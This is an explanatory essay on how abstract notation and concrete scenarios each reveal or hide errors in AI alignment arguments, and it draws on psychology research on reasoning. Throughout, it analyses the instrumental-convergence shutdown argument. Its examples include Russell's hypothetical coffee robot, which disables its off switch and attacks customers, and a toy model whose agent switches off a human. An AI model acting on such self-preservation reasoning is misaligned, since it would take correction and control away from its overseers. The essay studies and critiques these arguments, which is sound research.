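# Abstract Notation and Concrete Scenarios in AI Alignment Arguments: Which Errors Each Reveals and Hides

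## What are the two styles of argument, and what counts as an error in one?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that the people responsible for them intend. Much of the literature is about how systems more capable than today's would behave. Nobody can observe those systems yet, so its conclusions depend heavily on sound reasoning. Writers tend to present that reasoning either in abstract notation, with variables that stand for any agent, action or goal, or as a concrete scenario, a sequence of events in which one system does specific things in a specific place. A mistake that is easy to see in one style can be hard to see in the other.

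One of the best-known arguments in AI alignment has been made both in abstract notation and through concrete scenarios. Its conclusion is that a system with a goal will resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it any wish to survive.

### The shutdown argument, written twice

In abstract notation it goes roughly like this:

1. Agent A has a utility function U, and A always chooses the available option with the highest expected utility.
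2. For most functions U, A's expected utility is higher if A keeps running than if someone switches A off.
3. A has an option, D, that makes it less likely that anyone will switch A off.
4. Therefore, for most functions U, A will choose D.

Here, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it believes and prefers. Preferring one option to another roughly means considering it more desirable or choice-worthy, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Alignment Forum's entry *utility function* explains that an agent pursuing chocolate ice cream is after the ice cream, not some further thing called utility, and that the number only measures how strongly it pursues the ice cream compared with everything else it pursues.

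Expected utility is the average utility of an option, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses a formula that comes to this:

EU(a) = Σ U(w) × P_a(w)

The sum is over every way w the world might turn out, and P_a(w) is the probability of w supposing the agent does a. A decision theory is a rule for picking an option, given beliefs and preferences. The usual rule is "maximise expected utility", but causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to read P_a, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains.

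The concrete version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he imagined a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. In a slightly expanded version of his story, the robot is about to leave an office for the café across the street. Someone on the way might get scared and use the red switch on its back to turn it off, which would stop it from fetching the coffee, so the robot unscrews the switch before it leaves. In Russell's lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the robot then Tasers all the other customers at Starbucks.

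The robot's choice is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose its utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody presses the switch on the way. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Disabling it has an expected utility of 1 if nothing else can go wrong, so the robot disables it.

### Five kinds of error

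People who reject this conclusion have found quite different things wrong with it, and the differences matter, because each fault needs its own remedy.

Step 4 is invalid because it could be false even if everything before it were true. If unscrewing the switch takes so long that there is a 15% chance of the café closing first, disabling the switch has an expected utility of 0.85. That is less than the 0.9 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. Yet the robot still maximises expected utility, does better running than not, and has a way to make shutdown less likely. The numbered premises don't rule out similar drawbacks for most other goals. Gallow finds the same gap in a well-known statement of the general thesis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time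 it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants Goal Realization, and the claim that agents are likely to go after those things Goal Pursuit. Money from a bank robbery would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob the bank even if he could get away with it.

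Sceptics make invalid steps too. In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article against fears of an AI takeover. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others argued with them in a public comment thread, which survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The line under the article's title was that AI never needed to evolve and so did not develop a survival instinct. Alex Turner, who has proved theorems on the subject, objected in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that whatever did not evolve lacks one. (Turner calls the slip affirming the consequent. The textbook name is denying the antecedent.)

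A false premise is a different kind of error, because the reasoning can still be valid. LeCun's main objection in the 2019 debate was to a premise. He thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, so a robot whose only objective was to deliver coffee would never exist. He added that the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee. Russell replied that people build machines with badly chosen fixed objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximised clicks. Their disagreement is about what companies do, so checking the logic of the four steps can't settle it.

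An argument can also leave out a premise that its conclusion needs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points to such a gap in the usual abstract version, which moves from the claim that survival helps with a wide range of goals to the claim that agents with those goals will try to survive. Survival can help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so the argument needs some account of what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. Suppose the coffee robot also minds disobeying people, and tampering with the switch lowers its utility by 0.5. Its expected utility from tampering drops from 1 to 0.5, so it goes out without tampering. Russell's version makes the assumption of a single goal more explicit with the words "sole directive." The letter U could stand for any mixture of goals, but a reader who finds step 2 obvious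 has probably been picturing simple ones. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs something more basic, an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

Whether a gap in an argument counts as a hidden assumption or an invalid step depends partly on how charitably one reads it. Step 4 follows if we add the premise that disabling the switch has no downside. A strict reader will call the original step invalid, while a charitable reader will supply the premise and then ask whether it is true. Either reading is acceptable as long as someone writes the premise down.

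It is also an error for a term to change meaning partway through an argument. Russell wrote in Scientific American that the robot would have a "strong incentive" to make sure of success by disabling its switch. That can mean that the robot would be better off with the switch disabled, or that disabling it is the rational thing to do once all costs are counted. Gallow objects that informal discussions establish the weaker claim and then rely on the stronger one. "Has a utility function" can shift in a similar way. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from the research group AI Impacts, restates the old observation that any behaviour, even aimless twitching, maximises some utility function. If U can be as odd as that, step 1 is true of nearly everything, but step 2 becomes less plausible, because a thing that merely twitches has no reason to keep itself going.

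Finally, a model can lack something the argument depends on. In the 2019 debate, Russell described a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a small mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing the button. Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous for a robot, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that this was like denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was plainly right about the arithmetic, but checking the arithmetic cannot resolve the doubt Zador raised about whether the model resembles the world.

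What a model leaves out may matter a great deal. In the toy MDP, the human's press is a chance event. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that when the press is instead a choice that carries information, a robot unsure of what people want can have reason to keep its switch. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats as a separate question which models are informative for evaluating an argument about AI risk. Omissions can also make a system look safer than it is. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* warns that a powerful optimiser would exploit side-channels, routes that a simplified model leaves out, so the simplification could hide the danger under study.

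### Abstract is not the same as formal

An argument is abstract if its terms stand for any agent or any goal, and concrete if they refer to particular ones. It is formal if its terms and rules are exact enough for someone to calculate or prove the result, and informal if the reader has to judge whether one sentence supports the next. These two distinctions are separate, so a version of an argument that uses letters is not necessarily more rigorous than one that describes a particular case.

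Abstract writing is often informal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the shutdown argument in ordinary prose: staying on is useful for a wide range of reward functions (rules that score what a system does), because an agent that has shut down can't achieve most goals. The four numbered steps above are hardly more formal, despite their notation, because "most functions U" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to count functions. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* is both abstract and formal. It proves three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions and face a shutdown button. Russell's toy MDP is as concrete as his story about the robot, but it is formal enough for a reader to solve.

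| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract** | Thornley's theorems about any agent that meets stated conditions | The prose argument about "a wide range of reward functions" in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* |
| **Concrete** | Russell's toy MDP, with one coffee-fetching agent and one human, in the 2019 debate | Russell's story of the coffee robot in Scientific American |

Formality mainly helps with catching invalid steps and words that change meaning, because each term in a proof or calculation must keep one definition. It doesn't protect against false premises. A theorem about agents that care only about coffee can be correctly proved even if no such agent ever exists.

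### Possible, likely or nearly certain

"The robot will disable its switch" may mean that the robot could do this, probably would, or almost certainly would. Writers shift between these three claims, but evidence that it could happen gives little support to the two stronger ones.

An argument that an outcome is possible needs only one example, and the only check is whether that example is coherent. Russell's toy MDP passes this check. It shows that an agent with an ordinary goal and no survival instinct can have reason to switch off a human. But showing that an outcome is possible doesn't show that it is likely. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other, so infinitely many desires would also lead the robot not to use its switch. Zador made much the same complaint in the 2019 debate,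 using an arithmetic example. If someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, 642 and −638 are a solution, "but not a particularly natural or likely or good solution".

Anyone who claims that something is likely needs to say which goals and situations the probability covers. In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner concluded that nobody in the exchange had noticed this. He wrote that they should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective.

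The answer depends heavily on the set-up. Gallow draws the agent's desires at random, without favouring any outcome, and finds that in a single choice between two acts they are equally likely to favour either, so the robot is as likely as not to protect its switch. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also draws goals at random but lets the agent go on choosing afterwards. An agent that no longer exists has only one prospect, which is whatever happens without it. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get that same prospect by doing nothing, and that it has other options too. The agent's goals are then more likely than not to favour survival. Gallow also looks at sequences of choices and finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later, but he denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Writers who claim that "most" agents would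 resist shutdown are taking a side in this disagreement, usually without mentioning it.

A claim of near certainty needs still more support. A single exception refutes a claim about every case, but only exceptions common enough to matter refute a claim of near certainty. Its defender therefore has to show that exceptions are rare, which a vivid example can't do. Tarsney does prove a result of this strength. If one choice widens an agent's range of prospects in every direction, and the agent's goals are drawn at random, it will take that choice with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney concedes is a substantive assumption. He also concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options related so neatly.

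Claims of safety come in the same three strengths. In the 2019 debate, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% probability that people can fix misaligned values, while Russell was not.

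## Do people reason better about letters or about things?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared how people reason about letters with how they reason about familiar things. Their puzzles are far simpler than the shutdown argument, but most have an agreed answer, so experimenters can count mistakes. Familiar content helps people a lot in some puzzles and misleads them in others.

### Four cards and four drinkers

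The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* gives the traditional version. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards must be turned over to check this claim.

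Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break the rule, so a card needs to be turned over only if its hidden side could complete that pair.

- A: the back could show an odd number, which would break the rule. Turn it over.
- K: the rule covers only vowels, so nothing on the back could break it. Leave it.
- 4: a vowel on the back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant, because the rule doesn't reserve even numbers for vowels. Leave it.
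- 7: the back could show a vowel, which would break the rule. Turn it over.

Of the first 128 students who tried the task, five chose the correct cards, A and 7. 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone, so most students saw that A mattered but missed the 7. Those who picked the 4 seem to have read the rule backwards, as if every even number needed a vowel. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Wason later used examples and explanations to warn people against this reading, but very few of them got the answer completely right.

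In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox, psychologists at the University of Florida, asked people to imagine that they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. Suppose the four cards stand for four customers: one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 22 and one aged 16. The officer has to check the beer drinker, who might be too young, and the 16-year-old, who might be drinking beer. The cola drinker can be any age and the 22-year-old can drink anything, so neither needs checking.

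The beer drinker corresponds to the A and the 16-year-old to the 7. Nautilus reports that 75% of the people in the experiment got this version right, compared with 4% of Wason's first students. The two groups were different people in different countries, so the exact gap means little, but it is too big to ignore. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that the subject matter changes how well people perform even though the logical form stays the same. Language models show content effects too.

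### Why the bar is easier

Concreteness alone can't explain why the bar problem is so easy. Some early experiments suggested that people reason better about things than about letters. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes one from 1972 in which British subjects did well with a rule about the stamps that sealed and unsealed envelopes needed. Britain charged less for unsealed mail at the time. But when Griggs and Cox gave Americans the postage problem and another early problem about travel, they could not reproduce the benefit, even though an envelope is as concrete as a glass of beer.

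Familiarity might explain the difference between the drinking and envelope problems. On this account, people who solve the drinking problem barely reason. They remember what an offender looks like, such as a teenager with a beer, and pick the two cards that might reveal one. The American subjects had no such memory of an underpaid envelope.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people don't need specific memories because they learn a general way of handling permission, called a permission schema. If a rule requires you to meet a condition before you do something, you know to check anyone who is doing it and anyone who hasn't met the condition. Those checks match the two logically correct cards. Cheng and Holyoak found that American students with no experience of the postage rule did much better once they knew a reason for it. They also tested a permission rule with almost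 no content, roughly "to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P". About three in five people solved that version, compared with about one in five for an ordinary card rule. So people could do well with letters when the letters stood for an action and a condition for taking it.

Leda Cosmides proposed a narrower explanation in 1989. She argued that evolution has equipped people to catch cheats in social contracts, in which someone may take a benefit only after giving something up or meeting a requirement. She tested this with rules from invented cultures, such as one that allowed only men with a tattoo to eat cassava root. Most of her subjects picked out the potential cheats, although they had never enforced that rule. Cheng and Holyoak's account covers all permission rules, while hers covers only those that control a benefit someone could take unfairly. In both accounts, people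 rely on knowledge that Psychology in Action describes as "more abstract than specific memories but more concrete than context-free symbolic logic".

This dispute affects how much a concrete scenario is likely to help a reader of an alignment argument. Some claims about AI are permission rules. "If a system changes its own code, an engineer must have approved the change" has the same structure as the drinking rule, so people should find violations fairly easily. But the central claims of the shutdown argument are predictions, such as the claim that if a system is highly capable, it will resist shutdown. A reader might know one fact about each of four systems. One is highly capable, one is not, one resists shutdown and one accepts it. To test the claim, the reader needs to check whether the highly capable system resists shutdown and whether the system that accepts shutdown is highly capable.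 Collecting examples of systems that resist shutdown is the same mistake as turning over the 4, because no such example could show that the claim is false.

Nobody in this case is cheating or acting without permission, and readers have no memories of meeting a superintelligent robot. All three accounts therefore give some reason to expect a story about a robot in a café to help less than the story about the bar, however vivid it is. The experiments were not about AI, so this is an extrapolation.

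Wason's students may not have been as wrong as they looked. *From is to ought, and back* explains that the standard answer treats the rule as a claim about four cards that a single exception refutes. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater treat it as a claim about probability, as people often treat everyday "if" sentences. On that reading, the card showing 4 can be worth turning over.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 are highly capable and 20 resist shutdown. If every highly capable system resists, a randomly chosen resister has a 50% chance of being highly capable. If capability has nothing to do with resistance, the chance is only about 1%. Checking one resister is therefore quite informative. Checking one of the 980 systems that accept shutdown tells you very little, because the chances are 0% and about 1%. Claims about what "most"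 agents would do are closer to this case than to Wason's four cards. Looking for confirming examples may therefore be sensible, though a highly capable system that accepts shutdown would still refute a claim about all highly capable systems.

### When the conclusion is believable

Familiar content can also stop people from noticing a bad argument. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard showed this in 1983 with syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. They asked people to judge only whether the conclusion followed. People were much more likely to accept an argument if they believed its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. Here is one invalid syllogism in three versions:

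| | Believable | Unbelievable | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | All birds have lungs. | All birds have lungs. | All A are B. |
| Second premise | All sparrows have lungs. | All dogs have lungs. | All C are B. |
| Conclusion | All sparrows are birds. | All dogs are birds. | All C are A. |

Every sentence in the believable version is true, so it's easy to overlook that having lungs doesn't make a sparrow a bird. The unbelievable version has the same form but draws a false conclusion from true premises, which proves that the form is invalid.

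In Evans, Barston and Pollard's experiments, people accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. The figures for valid arguments were 89% and 56%. Disbelief made people much better at rejecting invalid arguments, but it also led them to reject nearly half of the valid ones. Someone who already expects AI systems to resist shutdown is therefore less likely than a sceptic to notice that step 4 of the shutdown argument doesn't follow, but the sceptic is more likely to reject a step that does follow.

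Replacing things with letters keeps people's opinions out of an argument, since nobody has opinions about whether all C are A, but it also makes counterexamples harder to think of. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* cites earlier research on two common fallacies. One is affirming the consequent, as in "If Rex is a dog, he has lungs; Rex has lungs; so he is a dog." The other is denying the antecedent, the mistake Turner found in the line about AI and survival instincts, as in "If Rex is a dog, he has lungs; Rex isn't a dog; so he has no lungs." Most people will think of a cat, which has lungs but isn't a dog, and reject both arguments. With letters, the second becomes "If P then Q; not P; so not Q," which doesn't suggest a counterexample, and people accept such arguments more often when the content is abstract.

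Participants in the paper's first experiment also tended to accept abstract versions of both fallacies under time pressure. The paper attributes this to people responding to matching terms, so that a conclusion about Q looks right if the premises were about P and Q.

The unbelievable version of the syllogism combines the advantages of both styles. To write it, somebody has to reduce the argument to its form and then fill in familiar things. Thorstad's bank robbery example worked this way. Few readers have a settled view about what a superintelligent system would do with a chance to gain power, but most know they wouldn't rob a bank just because the money would be useful.

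### One question, two answers

Logic gives a standard for judging the two versions of the card task and the syllogisms, but moral philosophy often has no such standard. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked students at the University of Utah to imagine Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They then randomly assigned the students an abstract or a concrete question.

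The abstract question was whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. The concrete question was about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of the students who read about Bill, 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

The two majority answers can't both be right, because if Bill is fully responsible, then a person in Universe A can be fully responsible. The long story might have made students forget which universe Bill lived in, so Nichols and Knobe tried a version with a single sentence about the murder. Half of those students still said that Bill could be fully responsible, far more than the 14% who answered the abstract question by saying that a person in Universe A could be.

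Nichols and Knobe thought the concrete form was probably the misleading one. On their favoured explanation, people believe that nobody is responsible in a universe like A, but a horrible crime makes them angry, and the anger interferes with how they apply that belief. To test this, they compared two concrete cases, a man who rapes a stranger and a man who cheats on his taxes. 64% said the rapist could be fully responsible in Universe A, but only 23% said so of the tax cheat. They also considered that emotion might be part of how people normally judge responsibility, or that people might have a way of judging particular cases that doesn't work on general questions. If either explanation is right, the answers about Bill may be the better guide to what people think.

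The difference between people's answers to abstract and concrete questions has held up better than the emotional explanation for it. Cova, in *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, calls the difference robust and cites Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), who replicated it in several countries. But other researchers had trouble reproducing the difference between the rapist and the tax cheat. When Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, pooled the known studies, emotion explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Cova also describes a study of patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions. They gave the same answers as healthy people, although their answers should have differed if anger were behind the usual responses to concrete cases.

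Cova prefers an explanation in which the abstract form is at fault. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias suggested that people mistake Universe A for a place where what people think and want makes no difference to what they do. Almost any philosopher would agree that nobody is responsible in such a place. An earlier experiment by Nahmias fits this suggestion. He described an imaginary planet on which prior causes fully determine every decision. When he said that the causes worked through the inhabitants' thoughts, desires and plans, 77% of people said that the inhabitants deserved credit or blame, compared with 19% when he mentioned only processes in the brain.

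Even proof that emotion shaped the concrete answers wouldn't show that those answers were wrong. *Explaining Compatibilist Intuitions About Moral Responsibility* objects that Nichols and Knobe never showed that a judgment involving emotion is a mistake.

Readers of alignment arguments can likewise judge the same claim differently in its abstract and concrete forms. Someone might agree that most agents would resist shutdown, then find it absurd that a coffee robot would Taser the other customers at Starbucks. The abstract claim may have hidden a bad assumption, or the story may have made a sound claim seem silly. The conflicting reactions show that something needs checking, but not which version is misleading.

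### An equation that meant nothing

Mathematical notation can also affect readers who don't follow it. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence gave an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects", but neither abstract mentioned such effects or anything the symbols could have stood for.

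Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the other one. The size of the advantage depended on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
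| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The advantages in the last two rows were statistically significant. There were too few medical readers to say much about them. People who had read over 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as people who had read 10 to 100, so practice at reading research didn't reduce the effect. Eriksson suspected that mathematical training made the difference, but noted that he hadn't tested this and that the groups might differ in some other way.

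The overall effect is small, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. Research on related effects gives it some support. Eriksson cites a 2008 experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. But when Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested this on undergraduates in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the superfluous neuroscience. Padding can impress experts, however. In the randomised trial reported in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, people who reviewed papers for a conference, or oversaw those who did, rated the quality of reviews. They gave reviews with useless extra text an average score of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the shorter originals.

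Machine-learning researchers, who write much of the alignment literature, have worried about the same thing in their own field. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) uses the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols without connecting them tightly. One of its authors recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The paper also mentions an optimiser, a method for training models, that performed well. Its inventors added a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the ones they were working on, and other researchers later showed the proof was wrong.

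*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) examined 8,624 papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that those with more equations tended to get higher scores from reviewers for their contribution. This correlation doesn't show that equations raise scores, because papers with more to contribute may need more equations.

Even plain numbers in a concrete example can distract people. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports three studies with 3,193 participants, which found that people tend to calculate when a problem contains numbers, even if the right answer requires no calculation. Raising the numerical demands of a problem led to more needless arithmetic and fewer correct answers. The calculation for the coffee robot carries a similar risk, because a reader can confirm that 0.9 is less than 1 without asking whether disabling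 the switch has a downside.

### From puzzles to alignment arguments

Someone checking the shutdown argument has to do some of what these puzzles require. To test a claim about every agent, the reader has to look for an agent that breaks it, just as people doing Wason's task have to turn over the 7 to see whether it breaks the rule. The reader also has to judge whether a conclusion follows while holding strong opinions about whether it is true. If there are equations, the reader has to work out whether they add anything to the argument.

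But the puzzles mostly test whether people can spot an invalid step. Wason gave his students the whole rule and didn't ask them whether it left out a fifth card. Alignment arguments often go wrong by leaving something out. A person could be excellent at the selection task and still not notice that the coffee robot has only one goal.

Readers of alignment arguments also differ from the people in these experiments. Most of the experiments used students or people recruited online, who spent a few minutes on each problem. Eriksson paid his participants 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Many readers of alignment arguments have technical training, which may protect them from being impressed by a meaningless equation. They can also spend days on an argument and discuss it with people who disagree, as Russell and LeCun did. But they are often judging how likely something is, and a detailed story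 can seem more probable than a vaguer claim that must be at least as probable. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy.

A more direct test would be to plant the same mistake in two versions of an alignment argument, one in notation and one about a particular system, and count how many readers find it in each.

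## Do worked examples help readers find mistakes?

A worked example shows a problem with each step of its solution. The coffee robot's calculation is a small worked example. Educational psychologists have run many experiments on worked examples, mostly in mathematics. These experiments mainly measure how well students learn to solve problems, not how well they notice mistakes in somebody else's solution.

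### Studying a solution instead of searching for one

*Ten quick tips for creating an effective lesson* contains a worked example from school algebra. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. (4x + 8)/2 = 5
2. 4x + 8 = 10
3. 4x = 2
4. x = 1/2

A student who sees only the first line has to search for the other three. Beginners tend to do this by comparing what they have with what they want and trying moves that might close the gap. Likourezos and Kalyuga explain that this puts a heavy load on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. That leaves little room for noticing the general pattern, which here is to undo the division before the addition. A student who reads the solution can attend to the pattern without searching.

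In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper proposed that studying worked examples helps people learn to recognize which method a problem needs. The researcher Andy Matuschak believes their paper was the first on the effect. Sweller and Cooper drew partly on chess research suggesting that experts rely on a large stock of remembered patterns. In the first of their five experiments, experienced algebra students were better than less experienced ones at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods. The other four tested whether worked examples help students acquire this knowledge. Later studies have repeatedly found that beginners learn more from worked examples than from tackling problems with little guidance.

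According to The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, a typical experiment has one group alternate between studying solutions and solving problems, while another group only solves problems. Both then take a test on the same material. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.48, or just under half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied worked examples would score higher than about 68% of the students who didn't.

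Readers of alignment arguments usually have to judge someone else's expected-utility calculation rather than produce their own. Learning the method should help them notice arithmetic mistakes, but it is less help in spotting a downside that the author left out. Following a tidy solution line by line might even make them less likely to question its first line, though we can't tell from these averages whether that happens.

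### Solutions with a mistake in them

Some experiments use wrong solutions on purpose. Here is the same equation with a common kind of slip:

1. (4x + 8)/2 = 5
2. 4x + 4 = 5
3. 4x = 1
4. x = 1/4

In line 2, the 8 was halved but the 4x was not. Lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from line 2, so a reader who checks only those later steps will find nothing wrong.

Studying wrong solutions helps students learn slightly more than studying correct ones or solving ordinary problems. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 42 papers that made these comparisons. The average benefit was g = 0.136, which would put the average student ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. The benefit was larger when students had to explain the error, or when the materials explained it for them.

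Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone worked better than either incorrect examples alone or a mix of the two. Asking students to explain the examples to themselves reduced the benefit, which seems to contradict Alemdag and colleagues. Perhaps explaining a correct solution adds little to reading it, while a student may not see what is wrong with an incorrect one until somebody explains it. Both teams pooled measures of learning, so neither average measures how much better students became at catching mistakes in unfamiliar work.

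Still, the finding about explanations suggests that an author who presents a known error should also explain why it is wrong. For example, step 4 of the shutdown argument moves from "staying on is useful" to "the agent will protect its switch". If an author prints this bad inference without comment, some readers could be left believing it.

### Using an example as a test

Putting x = 1/4 back into the original equation gives (1 + 8)/2, which is 4.5 rather than 5. This check is quick, and it works even for someone who doesn't know which line is wrong. It uses numbers to test the solution rather than to teach a method, as a worked example would.

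Mathematicians test conjectures, statements they suspect are true but haven't proved, in much the same way. Many fields have standard awkward cases that a specialist would try first, and topology and analysis have whole books of them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) examined how language models refuted published conjectures, and some of the counterexamples were simple. One was a graph of five points joined in a ring. Another, for a conjecture in number theory, was the trivial group, which has only one element.

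Some counterexamples were so simple that, according to the paper, the models had probably taken the conjecture in a sense its authors didn't intend. They may have been thinking only of larger or more interesting cases without saying so. If so, the simple counterexample exposed an unstated assumption, even if it didn't refute the idea they had in mind.

Critics of alignment arguments could keep a similar list of awkward agents. It might include one that wants to be switched off and one that would need an hour to remove its switch. The first would refute step 2 of the shutdown argument if that step were about all goals instead of most. The second shows that step 4 doesn't follow. Neither example needs a vivid story. Authors usually choose examples that fit their claims, as Russell did with the coffee robot, so readers often have to think of examples that don't.

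### The same problem in letters and in sentences

One experiment comes fairly close to testing the same mistake in abstract and concrete form. Schalk, Saalbach and Stern (2016), in *Approaches to Foster Transfer of Formal Principles*, taught Swiss undergraduates the logic of "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". Some students saw rules written in letters, such as "p → q", and others saw the rules applied to simple sentences. Everyone then took the same 44-problem test, which included Wason's card task, and took it again a week later.

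Ten of the logic problems appeared twice in the test, once with labels such as "Proposition 1" and once with sentences. Students had to say whether each was valid, invalid or undetermined. The three main groups got 65.0% of the labelled versions right and 61.9% of the versions with sentences, so concrete wording made the problems slightly harder. A week after the lesson, students who had learned from letters did better on the labelled versions, and students who had compared sentences did better on those with sentences.

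This was a test of applying rules that students had just spent up to an hour studying. Each problem contained everything they needed, so the result says little about whether they would notice a missing premise. The scores on the whole test may be more useful to someone deciding how to present an argument:

| What students studied | Correct straight after | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 58.5% | 61.2% |
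| Two sets of sentences, side by side | 62.2% | 64.6% |
| Letters beside one set of sentences | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| Two sets of sentences, one after the other | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| Nothing | 42.0% | not tested |

Students who compared two examples side by side reliably outperformed students who saw the same examples one after the other, but not students who saw only letters. Surprisingly, students given the letters and a single example did worse a week later than students given only the letters. Schalk and colleagues suspect that the students given the example matched each letter to a part of it and looked no further.

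Alignment writers often follow a general claim with a single story. A reader who sees "utility function U" next to a robot that wants coffee may take U to mean a wish for coffee, and not ask whether the claim holds for an agent that also minds disobeying people. Two stories side by side might work better, one in which the robot can unscrew its off switch without losing anything and one in which the café might close while it does so. Because the robot and its goal are the same in both, the contrast draws attention to what the robot could lose by tampering with the switch, which the general argument leaves out.

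### Newcomers and specialists

A worked example that helps a beginner can hinder someone who already knows the method. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that strong guidance may lose its value for more knowledgeable learners and can even harm their learning. They already have a mental model of the task and have to reconcile each printed step with it. *Ten quick tips* gives this as the reason software needs both tutorials and manuals, since a newcomer may find the manual incomprehensible, while the tutorial frustrates an expert.

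Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of the effect, covering 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners who knew little about the subject did better with more help, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.505). This is close to the average that Barbieri and colleagues found for worked examples in mathematics.

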